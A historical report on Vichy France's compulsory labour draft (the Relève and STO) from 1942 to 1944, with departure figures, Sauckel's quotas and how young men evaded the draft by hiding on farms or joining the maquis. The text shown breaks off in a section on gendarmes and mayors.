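# Forced labour conscription in France and the growth of the maquis in 1943

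## What was France's situation when Germany began taking its workers?

In February 1943 the French government began drafting whole age groups of young men to work in Germany. The scheme was called the Service du travail obligatoire (STO), or "compulsory labour service". Hundreds of thousands of French workers went to Germany between 1942 and 1944, most of them under some form of compulsion. Many others hid, and some of them formed the armed rural bands known as the maquis. Historians of the Resistance, the clandestine movements against the German occupier, generally think the draft contributed greatly to the Resistance's growth. But news of German defeats arrived in the same months, and it is not obvious how much each contributed. The report ends with a discussion of what the case suggests about people who serve a powerful AI.

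### The armistice and the zones

Germany invaded France in May 1940 and defeated its army in six weeks. Marshal Philippe Pétain, the 84-year-old hero of Verdun in the First World War, took over the government in mid-June and asked Germany for terms. On 22 June French and German generals signed an armistice in the forest of Compiègne. The German text, in *Dokumente über den Waffenstillstand mit Frankreich* (1940), has 24 articles.

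Under Article 2 the German army occupied everything north and west of a line across France. According to WW2DB's *Franco-German Armistice*, the line ran from the Swiss border at Geneva through Dole and Bourges to a point about twenty kilometres east of Tours, and from there south to Spain. Germany held about three-fifths of the country, including Paris and the whole Atlantic coast. In the rest, the "free zone", a French government continued to govern from the spa town of Vichy. Parliament met there on 10 July and gave full powers to Pétain, whose regime became known as "Vichy".

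Article 3 of the armistice did more than any other to shape the later labour draft. It gave Germany "all rights of an occupying power" in the occupied zone, and the French government agreed to support German orders by every means and have French officials carry them out. Article 4 disbanded the French army, except for the units needed to keep internal order. Article 18 made France pay for the troops who occupied it. None of the 24 articles obliged France to send civilians to work in Germany. Article 13 came closest, since it required France to provide repair work and railway staff, but it applied only inside the occupied zone. When Germany wanted French workers in large numbers, it had to seize them or persuade Vichy to deliver them.

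Vichy still had the administration it needed to deliver workers to Germany. It kept the prefects, who represented the state in each département (roughly a county), as well as the police, the gendarmes who policed the countryside, and the town halls. North of the demarcation line these officials worked under German supervision, but Vichy paid them and gave them most of their instructions. The town halls mattered as much as the police for a labour draft, because their clerks knew residents' addresses and ages and issued the ration cards needed to buy bread or meat lawfully. A man who ignored a summons therefore risked losing his rations as well as his liberty. France was unusual in occupied Europe because its workers were sent to the Reich under their own state's laws rather than German orders.

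French officials did not always do what Germany wanted. In *Résistance et population (1940-1944)*, the historian Marcot (1994) studied Franche-Comté, an eastern region on the Swiss border that the demarcation line cut in two. Vichy never accepted the line as a lawful frontier, and gendarmes on the southern side helped the guides who smuggled people across it. One gendarmerie report of September 1941 praised a guide, Fernand Valnet, for bringing over some 10,000 people, including 600 escaped prisoners of war. But French police also rounded up Jewish families on German orders in the summer of 1942. Whether a gendarme looked away depended a good deal on what his superiors wanted, and in 1943 they wanted the draft to succeed.

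Food shortages had meanwhile eroded Vichy's standing with the public. Vichy ran the rationing and blamed the British blockade for the shortages, but people could see the German requisitions. The prefect of the Doubs wrote in April 1942 that press and radio campaigns only left the impression that French officials were covering up their concessions to the occupier. People bought and bartered outside the official system, mayors signed false certificates, and gendarmes were slow to interfere. An inspector in the Jura compared the hides from official slaughter with the leather the tanners actually took in, and concluded that clandestine slaughter at least equalled legal slaughter in the first half of 1943. Marcot reads all this as civic disobedience on a large scale, which seems fair, though most of it was to get food. When men later went into hiding, farmers and village officials already knew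 how to feed people outside the rationing system.

The zones lost most of their meaning in November 1942. Allied troops landed in French North Africa on the 8th, and on the 11th German and Italian forces crossed the demarcation line and occupied the free zone in the south as well. People now spoke of a northern and a southern zone. By the end of the month Vichy had also lost the small army that the armistice had allowed it. Pétain stayed in office, and the ministries, police and town halls went on working. A worker in Lyon, who had until then faced only French authorities, now had foreign troops in his city.

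### The prisoners of war and the German labour shortage

Germany captured about 1.8 million French soldiers in 1940, around one adult man in ten. It moved most of them to the Reich and soon put them to work on farms and in factories. Article 20 of the armistice kept them prisoners until peace was concluded. In June 1940 that looked like a matter of months, because few people in the French government expected Britain to hold out. But Britain fought on and no peace treaty followed, so their captivity had no fixed end.

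Germany could bargain with the French prisoners of war it held. It was not obliged to free any of them, so it could demand something in return for each release, and almost every French village had families waiting for a husband or a son. The Vichy government had staked its reputation on working with Germany, and returning prisoners were the most visible result it could show. Prisoners' families also had their own reason to avoid provoking the Germans.

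Germany's demands on France changed after it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. German planners had expected a short campaign, but their army failed to take Moscow that winter, and the war in the east became one of attrition. The army called up men from industry to replace its dead and wounded, while also needing more guns and tanks from the factories those men had left. Germany brought in foreign workers to replace them. In March 1942 Hitler put Fritz Sauckel, the Nazi party chief of Thuringia, in charge of finding these workers, and Sauckel made his first demand on France within months.

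Pierre Laval, Pétain's head of government from April 1942, believed that France's future lay in a bargain with a victorious Germany. On 22 June 1942 he answered the German demand for workers by announcing the Relève ("relief", as when one guard relieves another), under which one prisoner would come home for every three skilled workers who went to Germany. In the same speech he said that he wished for a German victory, because without it communism would take over Europe. The writer Léon Werth, who had taken refuge in a small town on the edge of the Jura, called the offer blackmail over the prisoners in a diary entry that Marcot quotes. He thought the speech too crude for the people it was meant to win. Officials in Franche-Comté also reported poor reactions. The speech had offended a majority at Besançon, and an official at Belfort remarked drily that it had at least cleared up any ambiguity.

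### The Resistance at the end of 1942

A man who wanted to refuse could find very little organised help in 1942. Marcot describes the Resistance up to the end of that year as a minority with thin ties to the rest of the population. Most people saw its work as useless, or worse, since it wanted to bring France back into a war that had already done the country great harm. The Resistance always remained a minority. Marcot cites an estimate of some 500,000 people in the organised Resistance in the spring of 1944, in a country of about forty million.

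People had reason to fear harm. When individuals in the occupied zone cut telephone cables and fired on German soldiers in the summer of 1940, the Germans responded with curfews, fines and the arrest of local notables as hostages. In Franche-Comté such attacks almost stopped until 1942. In October 1941 German firing squads shot hostages at Châteaubriant, in the west. The armistice also threatened anyone who took up arms again. Under Article 10, German troops would treat French citizens who fought for Germany's enemies as irregulars, not soldiers.

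The resistance organisations were of two kinds, networks and movements. Networks gathered intelligence for the Allies or smuggled fugitives out of the country, and worked best when nobody knew they existed, while movements sought public attention. Chemins de mémoire's *The Resistance Movements*, from the French government's remembrance site, traces the movements back to isolated acts such as pushing leaflets through letterboxes at night. In the south, where Vichy was the authority people dealt with, the movements were mainly political and grew up around their underground newspapers, *Combat*, *Franc-Tireur* and *Libération*. In the north they gave priority to military action, and some had no newspaper. The Communist Party set up its own movement, the Front National, in spring 1941. The movements did not come together under one council until May 1943.

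Jean Moulin, a prefect whom Vichy had dismissed in November 1940, united the resistance groups. After his dismissal he surveyed them on his own initiative, mostly in the unoccupied zone, and then went to London, where he delivered a nine-page report on their activities, plans and needs. Musée de la Résistance en ligne reproduces it in *Rapport de Jean Moulin, 25 octobre 1941*. Progress after that was slow. During 1942 the southern movements built up small armed groups, and their leaders then disagreed over who should command them. Henri Frenay of Combat claimed the post because most of the men were his, but according to Chemins de mémoire the heads of Libération and Franc-Tireur refused to accept him.

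Sympathy for the Resistance was far more common than action, and the novelist André Malraux, who had fought for the Spanish Republic, shows why. When Claude Bourdet of the movement Combat tried to recruit him around the turn of 1942, Malraux told him to come back when he had money and arms. He gave Jean-Paul Sartre much the same answer, saying he was counting on Russian tanks and American aircraft. According to Marcot, Malraux joined in September 1943. Most French people by then wanted the Allies to win, but Marcot insists that this did not amount to resistance.

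The Resistance movements were also mostly urban, recruiting in factories, railway depots, universities and parish circles. There were some exceptions. At Larnod, a village near Besançon, young Catholics gathered and hid abandoned weapons in June 1940, and carried out a first attack in September 1942. The urban bias is clearer in the propaganda than in the recruitment. Of the organised Resistance's leaflets and papers in Franche-Comté, none addressed farmers in 1940 or 1941, 4 per cent did in 1942 (about one leaflet, as the collection is small), and 30 per cent did in 1943. Before the labour draft, the Resistance had hardly addressed the farmers whom evaders would soon need for shelter and food.

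In 1942 the Resistance could not bring out a crowd whenever it chose. In September communist leaflets called on people in the region to demonstrate for the 150th anniversary of Valmy, a victory of the French Revolution. Nobody came, and between August and October the police arrested about fifty resisters. Two calls earlier that year had succeeded. Housewives in the north demonstrated for more food, and on 14 July, the national holiday, crowds gathered in several southern towns, singing the Marseillaise at Lons-le-Saunier. Marcot concludes that the Resistance could mobilise people only where it met a need they already felt.

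Vichy was losing public support in the same months, but in 1942 that support did not pass to the Resistance. Pétain's veterans' organisation, the Légion, had recruited up to 8,000 members in the Jura by 1941. At its anniversary parade in August 1942, a police official counted about 250 people, mostly elderly, behind 70 men of its security service. Those who had dropped out were mostly at home, and there is little sign that they had joined anything else. The Resistance could do nothing to stop the first compulsory departures that autumn.

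### Evader, maquis and Resistance

Writers on this period often confuse three terms. An evader (*réfractaire*) was a man who disobeyed a labour summons or went into hiding to avoid one. The maquis were groups that hid in forests, hills and remote farms, at first for refuge and later also to fight, and a member was called a maquisard. The Resistance was the organised clandestine struggle against the German occupiers and their ally, the Vichy government.

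Marcot argues that evading the draft did not in itself make a man a resister. He defines resistance as a voluntary, clandestine fight that requires action meant to harm the occupier. An evader was protecting himself, while the people who forged his papers and hid him were resisters because they were working against the draft itself. One can object that an evader deprived Germany of a worker whatever his motive, and Marcot himself counts obstructing economic exploitation among the aims of resistance. He answers that intention matters and that declining to act differs from acting. The Resistance made the same distinction at the time, setting up a committee against the deportation of workers whose stated task was to turn evaders into resisters.

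French law has also kept evaders and maquisards separate. In 1989 a deputy, Jean Proriol, asked what the government would do to give both groups war veterans' benefits. The ministry replied, in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 15510*, that the two words describe very different situations. Evaders have had their own legal status since 1950, with compensation for injuries they suffered in hiding. A veteran's card normally requires three months in a fighting unit, and an evader qualifies only if he went on to join one.

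Suppose Paul, a 21-year-old fitter in Besançon, gets a summons for Germany in March 1943. On the day he should report, he cycles to his uncle's farm instead. He stays there until the liberation, milking cows and eating food that his uncle does not declare. Paul is an evader from the first day, but he is never a maquisard, because he lives with a family and belongs to no band. He is also never in the Resistance, because he does nothing against the Germans beyond avoiding them. The schoolteacher who brings him a false identity card in June is in the Resistance, though she has never received a summons or held a gun. If Paul had left the farm that autumn for a camp of twenty men in the forest, he would have become a maquisard. But if the camp had no link to a movement and did nothing but hide, he would still not have been a resister in Marcot's sense.

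## How did German demands for French workers grow from 1940 to 1944?

### Paid volunteers, 1940 to spring 1942

German labour offices began opening in the Paris region in August 1940, and firms such as Krupp and IG Farben recruited there. More than a million people in France were out of work that summer. The Germans offered better pay than a worker could earn at home, and kept the gap wide by holding down French wages. Nobody was legally obliged to go. Volunteers got the same terms as German workers and, under an agreement of March 1941, eight weeks of support for the families they left behind.

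Vichy called its position "neutrality", but *L'inspection du travail et la main-d'œuvre sous l'Occupation* (De Taillac, 2020), a history of the French labour inspectorate, shows that French labour offices put up the German recruiters' posters and summoned the unemployed to hear their offers. Some of this help amounted to pressure. At Bourges, the German army ordered the regional inspector to stop the dole of laid-off workers who refused to go to Germany. *La Résistance face au Service du Travail Obligatoire* (Spina, 2019) describes how the Germans also rounded up workers by force in 1940 and 1941 in the Nord and Pas-de-Calais, which they ran from Brussels.

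Few people volunteered. Spina counts 250,000 in four years, 70,000 of them women, which was the lowest rate in western Europe relative to population. German orders had revived French industry, and by June 1942 only 90,000 people were unemployed. The monthly number of volunteers fell from 12,000 at the end of 1941 to 8,500 in early spring 1942. That spring the Germans also kept volunteers in Germany after their contracts had run out.

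### The Relève

On 15 May 1942 Sauckel demanded 250,000 workers for Germany by the end of July, 150,000 of them skilled. He wanted another 100,000 for the Todt Organisation, the German construction corps that was fortifying the French coast. Three days earlier Laval had written to Ribbentrop, the German foreign minister, that he wanted as many Frenchmen as possible to replace the German workers leaving for the eastern front. According to Spina, Laval knew that volunteers would never be enough and that compulsion would follow, but he and Sauckel agreed to try a voluntary scheme first.

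On 22 June Laval announced the Relève, a scheme under which Germany would release one prisoner of war for every three skilled workers who went to work there. The 150,000 workers Sauckel wanted would therefore bring 50,000 men home. Joining was voluntary, so nobody needed an exemption. Unskilled volunteers did not count towards the exchange. The prisoners were to be peasants, so Laval was in effect asking factory workers to leave for the sake of farming families. Vichy also offered a bonus to volunteers' families. On 11 August Laval went to Compiègne to greet the first returning prisoners, and a train of workers left for Germany the same day.

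By 1 September only 17,000 skilled workers had gone. Spina gives 50,000 departures for the summer, which presumably includes the unskilled. Sauckel had already issued a decree on 22 August for forced recruitment throughout the occupied countries. By then the voluntary Relève had lasted exactly two months.

### The law of 4 September 1942

Four days after Sauckel's decree, Dr Michel, who ran the economic side of the German military administration in Paris, wrote to Vichy asking for a ban on changing jobs without official approval, the registration of everyone without full-time work, and a decree to mobilise workers for Germany. The letter is in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), because a French prosecutor, Herzog, read it out at the trial of the German leaders. French and German officials drafted the law together on 2 September at the Hôtel Majestic, the German headquarters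 in Paris, and the French cabinet adopted it two days later. Four ministers at first refused to sign, and one of them, the agriculture minister Jacques Le Roy Ladurie, resigned.

Men aged 18 to 50 and single women aged 21 to 35 now had to do any work the government judged useful to the nation. In practice officials took men from industrial firms and largely left farming alone. Officials could grant some exemptions for age and family. In the Calvados, they excused former prisoners of war, men over 40, widowers with children and fathers of more than three. A man who left was to receive a bonus of 1,000 francs and get his job back when he returned, and his family would receive half his wages while he was away.

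Each firm sent the labour inspectorate a list of its staff, and officials set the number of workers it had to give up. From mid-October they added 25 per cent to this number to allow for men who were unfit or failed to appear. A Franco-German commission visited the factory, and the French inspector gave a speech about the prisoners. He then sent each man on the list a letter with the dates of his medical examination and his train. If a man would not sign the German contract, the inspector could sign it for him.

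Some inspectors undermined the procedure while carrying it out. On 5 October 1942 Jean Isméolari addressed the workers of the Bendix factory at Clichy, outside Paris, with a German delegate beside him who knew no French. He begged them not to sign, and nobody did. He said they would get the money anyway, but that after Germany lost the war, a man who had signed a voluntary contract could claim nothing for an injury.

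Most factories still gave up their men. At the Gnome et Rhône aircraft-engine works in Paris, the management posted the names of 445 workers that month. Of one group of 410, doctors found 111 unfit, 204 signed and 95 refused. In all, de Taillac counts 239,750 departures between June and December, about 95 per cent of what Sauckel had demanded. Nearly 200,000 of them came after late September. Herzog told the Nuremberg court that French workers' resistance had made this first plan fail. His claim is inconsistent with these figures and with a letter in the same transcript, in which Sauckel told Hitler that the first French programme was complete by the end of December.

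German officials broke the rule that single men should go first. In Lorraine, they took fathers, veterans of both wars and men in their fifties. In December, 51 workers at Gnome et Rhône's Gennevilliers plant disappeared after officials picked them for Germany. German police took 46 others, regardless of age or family situation, and put them on a train that evening. They also held 17 men hostage until everyone on the list reported.

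### Why Vichy passed a law of its own

The German decree of 22 August would have applied in France if Vichy had done nothing. Laval wanted a French law so that his government would keep control and could still claim to be sovereign. Belgium had no government of its own on its soil, and the German military commander ordered the labour controls there in October 1942. In the Netherlands, the German commissioner, Seyss-Inquart, issued the decrees. Denmark never had a labour law of this kind.

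According to de Taillac, Belgian officials and judges were reluctant to hunt people whose only offence was against a German order. In France the offence was against French law, and French inspectors, town halls and gendarmes had to enforce it. A Frenchman who stayed at home was disobeying his own state, which is one reason so many went. In the first months Laval tried to soften the law by refusing to punish men who failed to report, and he objected to Germans punishing a breach of French law. The German commanders in the départements often ignored him and made their own threats. At Nantes they announced that they would treat a worker who refused the contract as a saboteur.

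Herzog, who was prosecuting Sauckel at Nuremberg, argued that the defendants, above all Sauckel, had imposed the French labour laws. He had every reason to stress German pressure, but the evidence for it is good. Michel's letter contains most of the September law in outline, and in February 1943 Sauckel told colleagues in Berlin that he had won Laval over to compulsory service only after difficult discussions. Laval's letter to Ribbentrop is harder to fit into this account, because he wrote it before Sauckel had presented his demand. Laval seems to have offered French workers freely and then been forced to accept compulsion on a scale and at a speed that he did not control.

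### The draft by year of birth

Hitler decided on 4 January 1943 that recruiters no longer needed to show the French any particular consideration. A week later, Sauckel told German labour officials in Paris that the armaments industry had to release 200,000 key workers to the army by the end of March. To replace them, he wanted 150,000 skilled and 100,000 unskilled French workers by mid-March.

By February 1943, Vichy had drawn heavily on the factories, some of which were making weapons for Germany. Many workers also resented being the only ones who had to go, and the Germans used that complaint to argue for spreading the burden. The law of 16 February 1943 created the STO, a two-year service for young men of every occupation. It applied first to those born in 1920, 1921 and 1922, although Spina starts the range in the last three months of 1919. The September 1942 law stayed in force, so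 officials could still pick older men from the factories.

Vichy presented the new draft, the STO, as a national duty that would apply equally to everyone, replacing the military service France could no longer require. The work could be in France or Germany. On the day the law appeared, Sauckel told his Berlin colleagues that he now had three whole age groups to choose from. Farmers were exempt and students could defer their service. Women were not called, and Sauckel later complained to Hitler that Pétain was the main obstacle to conscripting them.

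In April Sauckel offered prisoners of war the chance to become civilian workers in Germany, with fewer guards and a period of leave in France. Those who accepted lost their Red Cross parcels and diplomatic protection as prisoners, while their work, housing and rations stayed the same. Of the first 1,000 men who went on leave, 43 did not go back. By August, 2,000 out of 8,000 had stayed in France, and there was no third round of leave.

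### From registration to the train

Suppose André, a bank clerk born in May 1921, lives in Saint-Jean-de-Maurienne, a small town in Savoie. Early in February 1943 he sees a poster from the prefect telling men of his age to register by the end of the month. He goes to the town hall and gives his date of birth, his trade and his employer. Registering does not yet commit him to anything, but a man who fails to register loses his ration cards, and the mayor must put his name on a list.

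On 27 February the authorities in André's canton send out summonses to the medical board (Spina reproduces one with that date). André goes, as the great majority did, because a doctor may give him a medical exemption certificate. The doctor passes him as fit, and he then receives his order for Germany with the date of his train.

André now has two or three days to find somewhere to hide and someone who will feed him without ration cards. He also needs false papers if he is to travel. Paul, the Besançon fitter, had an uncle with a farm, but André knows nobody outside the town. Officials in Paris had used the same timetable the previous October, when they gave a worker who had ignored his first summons 24 hours to see the doctor and then three days to be at the station. Under the September law, a few inspectors in Savoie gave men eight to ten days so that they could make other arrangements.

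An official at the station ticks André's name off a list. The regional inspector at Poitiers later claimed to have helped men escape at this point, after they had been recorded as departed. André boards the train. If he had not come to the station, his name would have gone to the police.

Spina puts the number who left in the six weeks after the law at 165,000.

### The farmers' turn, and the demand for 500,000 more

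On 9 April 1943 Sauckel asked for another 120,000 workers in May and 100,000 in June. Departures had slowed that month, and the new French office that ran the draft was short of staff. On 5 June Laval gave the regional prefects full powers to override other officials. That day Vichy also withdrew every exemption for men born in 1922, including the one for farmers, which had lasted less than four months.

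Vichy also made it harder to avoid the draft unnoticed. From June, the police could ask a man for a work card, which showed that he had an approved job. From 15 July, students who had not complied could no longer attend their faculties.

Sauckel wrote to Hitler on 27 June that he could find a million more people for war work in France and send another 500,000 men and women to Germany by the end of the year. Hitler approved, but when Sauckel demanded the 500,000 from Laval on 6 August, Laval refused. Laval had bargained and delayed over earlier demands, then largely complied. By August there were few men left whom the authorities could find and send to Germany, and another German minister was ready to offer him different terms.

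### Protected factories and the last demand

Albert Speer, the minister who ran German armaments production, thought that French workers would produce more in French factories than in the Reich, where Sauckel could no longer bring them in large numbers. On 17 September 1943 he reached an agreement with Jean Bichelonne, the French minister for industrial production. Factories that made at least 80 per cent of their output for Germany became protected, and their workers were exempt from being sent to Germany. Transfers to Germany were to stop until the end of the year. In exchange, Vichy tied French industry still more closely to German orders. The draft laws remained in force for everyone else, but a young man could now lawfully avoid being sent to Germany by working in a protected factory.

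Sauckel objected to the arrangement. In January 1944 he and other Nazi leaders set France a new quota of one million workers, according to press reports on the trial reprinted in *The Nuremberg Trial*. That month he warned Hitler that he could promise nothing for 1944 without German police. On 1 February Vichy extended liability to men aged 16 to 60 and to childless women aged 18 to 45. In March Sauckel told a meeting in Berlin that, after five or six hours of talks, he had got Laval to accept the death penalty for French officials who sabotaged the recruitment. He also complained, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript of the meeting, that a protected factory simply meant one "protected against Sauckel".

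Few workers went. On 23 June 1944, seventeen days after the Allied landings in Normandy, the authorities officially suspended forced departures. Men who had left in March 1943 for two years were due home in March 1945, but the German authorities did not release them, and they had to wait for the Allied armies.

### How many workers left

| Sauckel action | Dates | Workers demanded for Germany | Workers who left |
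|---|---|---|---|
| First | June to December 1942 | 250,000 | 239,750 |
| Second | January to March 1943 | 250,000 | about 250,000 |
| Third | April to December 1943 | 220,000 for May and June, then 500,000 more by the end of the year | roughly 110,000 to 170,000 by August, and few afterwards |
| Fourth | January to June 1944 | 1,000,000 | at most a few tens of thousands |

The number for the third action is an estimate. Spina counts more than 600,000 forced departures before August 1943, and subtracting the first two actions leaves at least 110,000. He also writes that Sauckel's French programme was 92 per cent fulfilled by that summer. If that is a share of the 720,000 workers due by the end of June, about 660,000 had left, some 170,000 of them in the third action. This second estimate may be higher because it includes volunteers, whom the Germans could count towards a quota.

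Spina's doctoral thesis, *La France et les Français devant le service du travail obligatoire (1942-1945)*, puts the total forced to leave between September 1942 and the summer of 1944 at 600,000 to 650,000. His later article uses the upper figure. The range is partly due to incomplete records. Herzog warned in 1946 that some had been destroyed, and that governments had only second-hand information where the Germans had taken workers directly. It is also hard to separate volunteers from conscripts, since an inspector might have signed the contract of a man who refused to. The first action also includes people who left under the voluntary Relève, before compulsion began. The total should not include the volunteers of 1940 to early 1942 or the prisoners who became civilian workers.

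France sent 92 per cent of the workers Germany demanded, the highest rate in occupied Europe. The share of summoned men who obeyed was lower, because officials named more men than they needed and replaced those who vanished. In Savoie, they named 2,601 workers under the September law, and only 406 left. Doctors rejected 670 and another 785 did not appear. Other regions made up the shortfall, above all Paris, where inspectors and German officials issued about half of all the contracts.

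## Why did most men obey at first, and why had departures collapsed by the summer of 1943?

### Departures from Franche-Comté

Marcot followed departures from Franche-Comté through all four Sauckel actions, mainly using German files. The September 1942 law worked well there at first, and 4,367 workers left between 1 October and 18 December. Early in 1943 the Germans demanded 4,620 more. By mid-March 3,578 had gone, and by the end of April 4,211, or 91 per cent. The third demand was for only 2,625 workers by 30 June, but by 23 September, almost three months after the deadline, the Germans had received 839, or 32 per cent. About 500 more left between October 1943 and November 1944.

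The agreement on protected factories explains little of this fall, because it came eleven weeks after the deadline that Franche-Comté missed so badly. It can explain only why so few men left afterwards.

Men were leaving in their thousands even though they and their neighbours already hated the draft, so growing dislike does not by itself explain why departures later collapsed. In December 1942 the German commander at Besançon wrote with satisfaction that the workers had left without the smallest demonstration. In the same report he wrote that Pétain and Laval had lost the population's confidence for good, and that even French people who favoured collaboration had become hostile since the departures.

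### Why men boarded the trains

Prefects elsewhere described the same mixture of dislike and obedience in their monthly reports. *Les Cahiers du Comité d'histoire* (Comité d'histoire des administrations chargées du travail, 2003) contains Vichy's summaries of these reports. In October 1942 the German authorities arranged a farewell lunch for 200 skilled workers from the national factory at Châtellerault, south of Tours. They asked for extra meat, wine and cigarettes, and booked a piano. None of the workers or their relatives came, but the men still left for Germany. In the Nord that autumn, most workers signed their contracts once the German offices summoned them.

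Many families saw the summons as a kind of military call-up. Generations of Frenchmen had grown up with conscription and knew that gendarmes came for men who did not report. Spina quotes Serge Ravanel of the movement Libération-Sud, who remembered parents terrified that a son would go to Germany but afraid of the disgrace if he ignored the order. People "hardly dared listen to us", Ravanel wrote, and they often threw the movement's messengers out of the house.

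A man in hiding would also have no valid papers or ration cards, and his family would lose the half-wage they could draw if he left for work service. That October, prefects reported that workers agreed to go only for the payments.

If a man vanished, officials still had a quota to fill and might send someone else, such as an older workmate who was a veteran with children. By December 1942 the prefect of the Calvados expected to take fathers of four because he could not force certain bachelors to sign, and a bachelor who stayed at home there could probably guess who would go instead.

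Men also faced the threat of punishment. The law of February 1943 set prison terms of three months to five years and fines of up to 100,000 francs, and doubled them for a second offence. Even before that, some southern prefects had begun interning men who refused. The prefect of the Tarn instead preferred to have the police seize defaulters, explain the penalties and then let them promise on their honour to join the next convoy, and he reported excellent results.

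Coercion did not work equally well everywhere. In January 1943, 30 to 35 per cent of the men called up in some southern departments still failed to appear. German troops had been in the south only since the previous November, so these figures fit Spina's finding that departures rose with the density of the German presence.

The Resistance still had little help to offer. Few people thought of keeping evaders alive in the woods in winter. Moulin planned workers' resistance offices to give evaders temporary help, but he could not afford to support them for long and the offices never got going. Most of the workers whom the Germans wanted lived in the industrial north, where the Resistance was less coordinated and poorer. As late as May 1943 Moulin was giving the southern movements four times as much money as the northern ones.

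### Strikes and station protests

The biggest strikes against the draft broke out in October 1942 without any call from the Resistance. At Nantes they lasted from the 10th to the 20th, and the town council resigned in solidarity. On the 15th railwaymen stopped work at the depots of Oullins, outside Lyon, and the strike spread through the region to 12,000 people. Vichy gave way and released the strikers its police had arrested. Some resisters hoped for a general insurrection, but Moulin and the trade unionists blocked any order to widen the strike because they thought it too dangerous. In early January 1943 the prefect broke a poorly coordinated strike at Firminy, in the Loire.

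On 6 January 1943 the Resistance called people out at Montluçon in central France. A crowd at the station held up a train of conscripts and urged them to escape. Many of the men at first refused to get off. During the night the authorities caught most of those who did, and they put them back on a train the next day.

The Peugeot works at Sochaux, in Franche-Comté, employed 6,700 people. On Saturday 27 February 1943 German military police raided the area for workers. On Monday morning 680 employees stayed away, and at half past nine a Franco-German commission entered the plant and picked 150 men. The first men it called fled the factory. At eleven the management posted a notice, presented as a message from the Germans, warning that police would come at two if the others did not comply. Marcot counts 4,690 absentees that day, so most of the workforce must have walked out during the day. They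 returned only after the sub-prefect of Montbéliard promised there would be no more raids.

On 9 and 10 March Gaullists, communists and Catholics together called a general strike at Romans-sur-Isère, in the Drôme, and people blocked the railway line, but this delayed the train by a few hours at most. Large demonstrations that month at Lannemezan, Mazamet and Saint-Claude did not stop departures either, and the Germans left the crowds alone. The communist leader Georges Guingouin blew up a viaduct near Limoges on the eve of a departure, but the convoy took another route.

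Strikers won more than the crowds at the stations, perhaps because they could stop production that the Germans wanted. But even at Oullins and Peugeot they won only the release of prisoners or an end to raids, and the draft went on. Spina notes that in early 1943 people were blaming the Allies, de Gaulle and the Resistance for failing to stop the draft. The strikes and station protests probably did more to show men how many others were angry than to keep them in France.

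### Legal ways out

A man could avoid being sent to Germany without going underground. In his thesis, *La France et les Français devant le service du travail obligatoire (1942-1945)*, Spina coins the word *refusance* for this kind of refusal, which included taking a protected job, getting a false medical certificate and joining the police. A man who managed one of these kept his name, home and ration cards.

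Medical exemptions were common early on. In November 1942 doctors in some towns were rejecting 25 per cent of the men they examined. The prefect of the Yonne suspected some doctors of leniency, had the rejected men re-examined and recovered a number of workers. Later, the labour inspector Jean Isméolari, who had told the Bendix workers not to sign, ran semi-official review commissions in Paris. According to Spina, Isméolari and his 85 assistants kept 30,000 people out of the draft, and nobody ever denounced him.

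Other men took jobs that exempted them. In the Rouen region in March 1943, half of the call-up orders came back to the prefects with a note that the man already worked for the Todt Organisation. These men avoided work in Germany by working for the Germans in France, often close to home. In the hills of the Vosges, the prefect found farms of a few hectares with two or three men aged 18 to 25, all registered as farmers. He called up about a hundred of these part-time farmers for Todt sites. The agriculture ministry protested, the German director of agricultural services took its side, and the prefect gave way.

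German employers in France and Sauckel's recruiters were competing for the same men. In June, southern prefects said the main obstacle to filling their quotas was hiring by Todt and by French services working for German troops. That makes *refusance* hard to count as disobedience. But it cut the number of men available for the trains long before large numbers of evaders were in hiding, and it showed people that a summons need not be final.

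### The demand for an equal burden

Spina's thesis also finds that people at first cared less about escaping the draft, or helping others escape, than about making every group bear it equally. Mass disobedience came later. The reports printed by the Comité d'histoire des administrations chargées du travail contain many complaints about unequal treatment. In January 1943 the prefect of the Yonne wrote that people could hardly accept the departure of fathers while idle, fashionable young bachelors stayed at home. The law of February 1943 partly met this complaint, and northern prefects reported in April that people generally approved of it because fewer fathers were leaving.

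The exemptions then became the new grievance. In March the prefect of the Loir-et-Cher thought people would have accepted the draft better if one whole age group had gone to Germany without exception, as in the old conscription. His colleague in the Allier wrote in April that privileged cases gave defaulters an apparent justification, and that in the face of sacrifice "equality is a form of justice". Prefects had their own reasons to say this, since every exemption made a quota harder to fill and complaints about fairness were safer to pass on than complaints about the draft itself. Still, the demand for equal treatment appears in industrial and rural departments of both zones, so the prefects probably did not invent it.

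In June, Vichy did what these prefects had asked and withdrew all exemptions for men born in 1922. The northern prefects reported that the public approved of the measure as social justice. It satisfied townspeople, but it also took young farmers just before the harvest, from the families best able to hide men. The prefect of the Haute-Savoie foresaw that the young farmers' departure would give their families another pretext for sheltering evaders.

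### Farms that took men in

Spina counts nearly 250,000 evaders in all, of whom about three-quarters hid on farms and a tenth at home. Resistance escape lines, helped by the mayor, priest or schoolteacher, often brought a man to a farmer they trusted and gave him false papers. Other men found their own farm. By July even a man like André, the bank clerk, who knew nobody in the countryside, could expect to find shelter and work. The prefect of the Loire-Inférieure, around Nantes, wrote that month that evaders had usually left home and easily got jobs on isolated farms or in forestry.

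In Franche-Comté, the underground paper *La Franche-Comté Libre* was asking farmers to house and feed evaders as early as February 1943. Marcot thinks the Resistance succeeded with farmers because it asked for what they were readiest to give, personal help with a visible result. They would feed a man, or risk their lives for him, more readily than give money. Some already had experience, because nearly everyone around Parcey and in the Val d'Amour, near the demarcation line, had at some point fed, sheltered or guided a fugitive.

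Farmers also helped because they were short of labour, with so many men in German camps and few of them brought back by the Relève. In November 1943 the southern movements' branch at Salins, in the Jura, accused some farmers of working evaders in the fields all summer and sending them away as winter approached. Farmers did not help everywhere. Marcot cites Christian Font's study of the Aveyron, in the southern uplands, which found that farmers were mostly absorbed in their own production and few quietly helped the Resistance. The British historian H. R. Kedward, who worked on the rural south as a whole, thought that the entry of country people into resistance was the turning point. Font and Kedward disagree partly because the countryside varied so much from one department to the next.

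News from Germany made hiding look more reasonable. In April the first letters from the men who had left relieved some families. By June many letters described workers sitting idle, and southern prefects reported that people commonly spoke of "deportation". More than 100,000 conscripts who came home on leave did not go back.

### Gendarmes and mayors

The Musée Voulgre tells the stories of two men from the Dordogne, in the south-west, who were summoned in May 1943. One of them, Marc Boyer, reported. On the train he and some friends thought of escaping, but Vichy's new paramilitary force, the Militia, was guarding both sides and nobody could open a door. After a camp at Limoges he reached a barracks in Dijon, where he was surprised to find he could walk out. He went to the station to escape, but it was heavily guarded.

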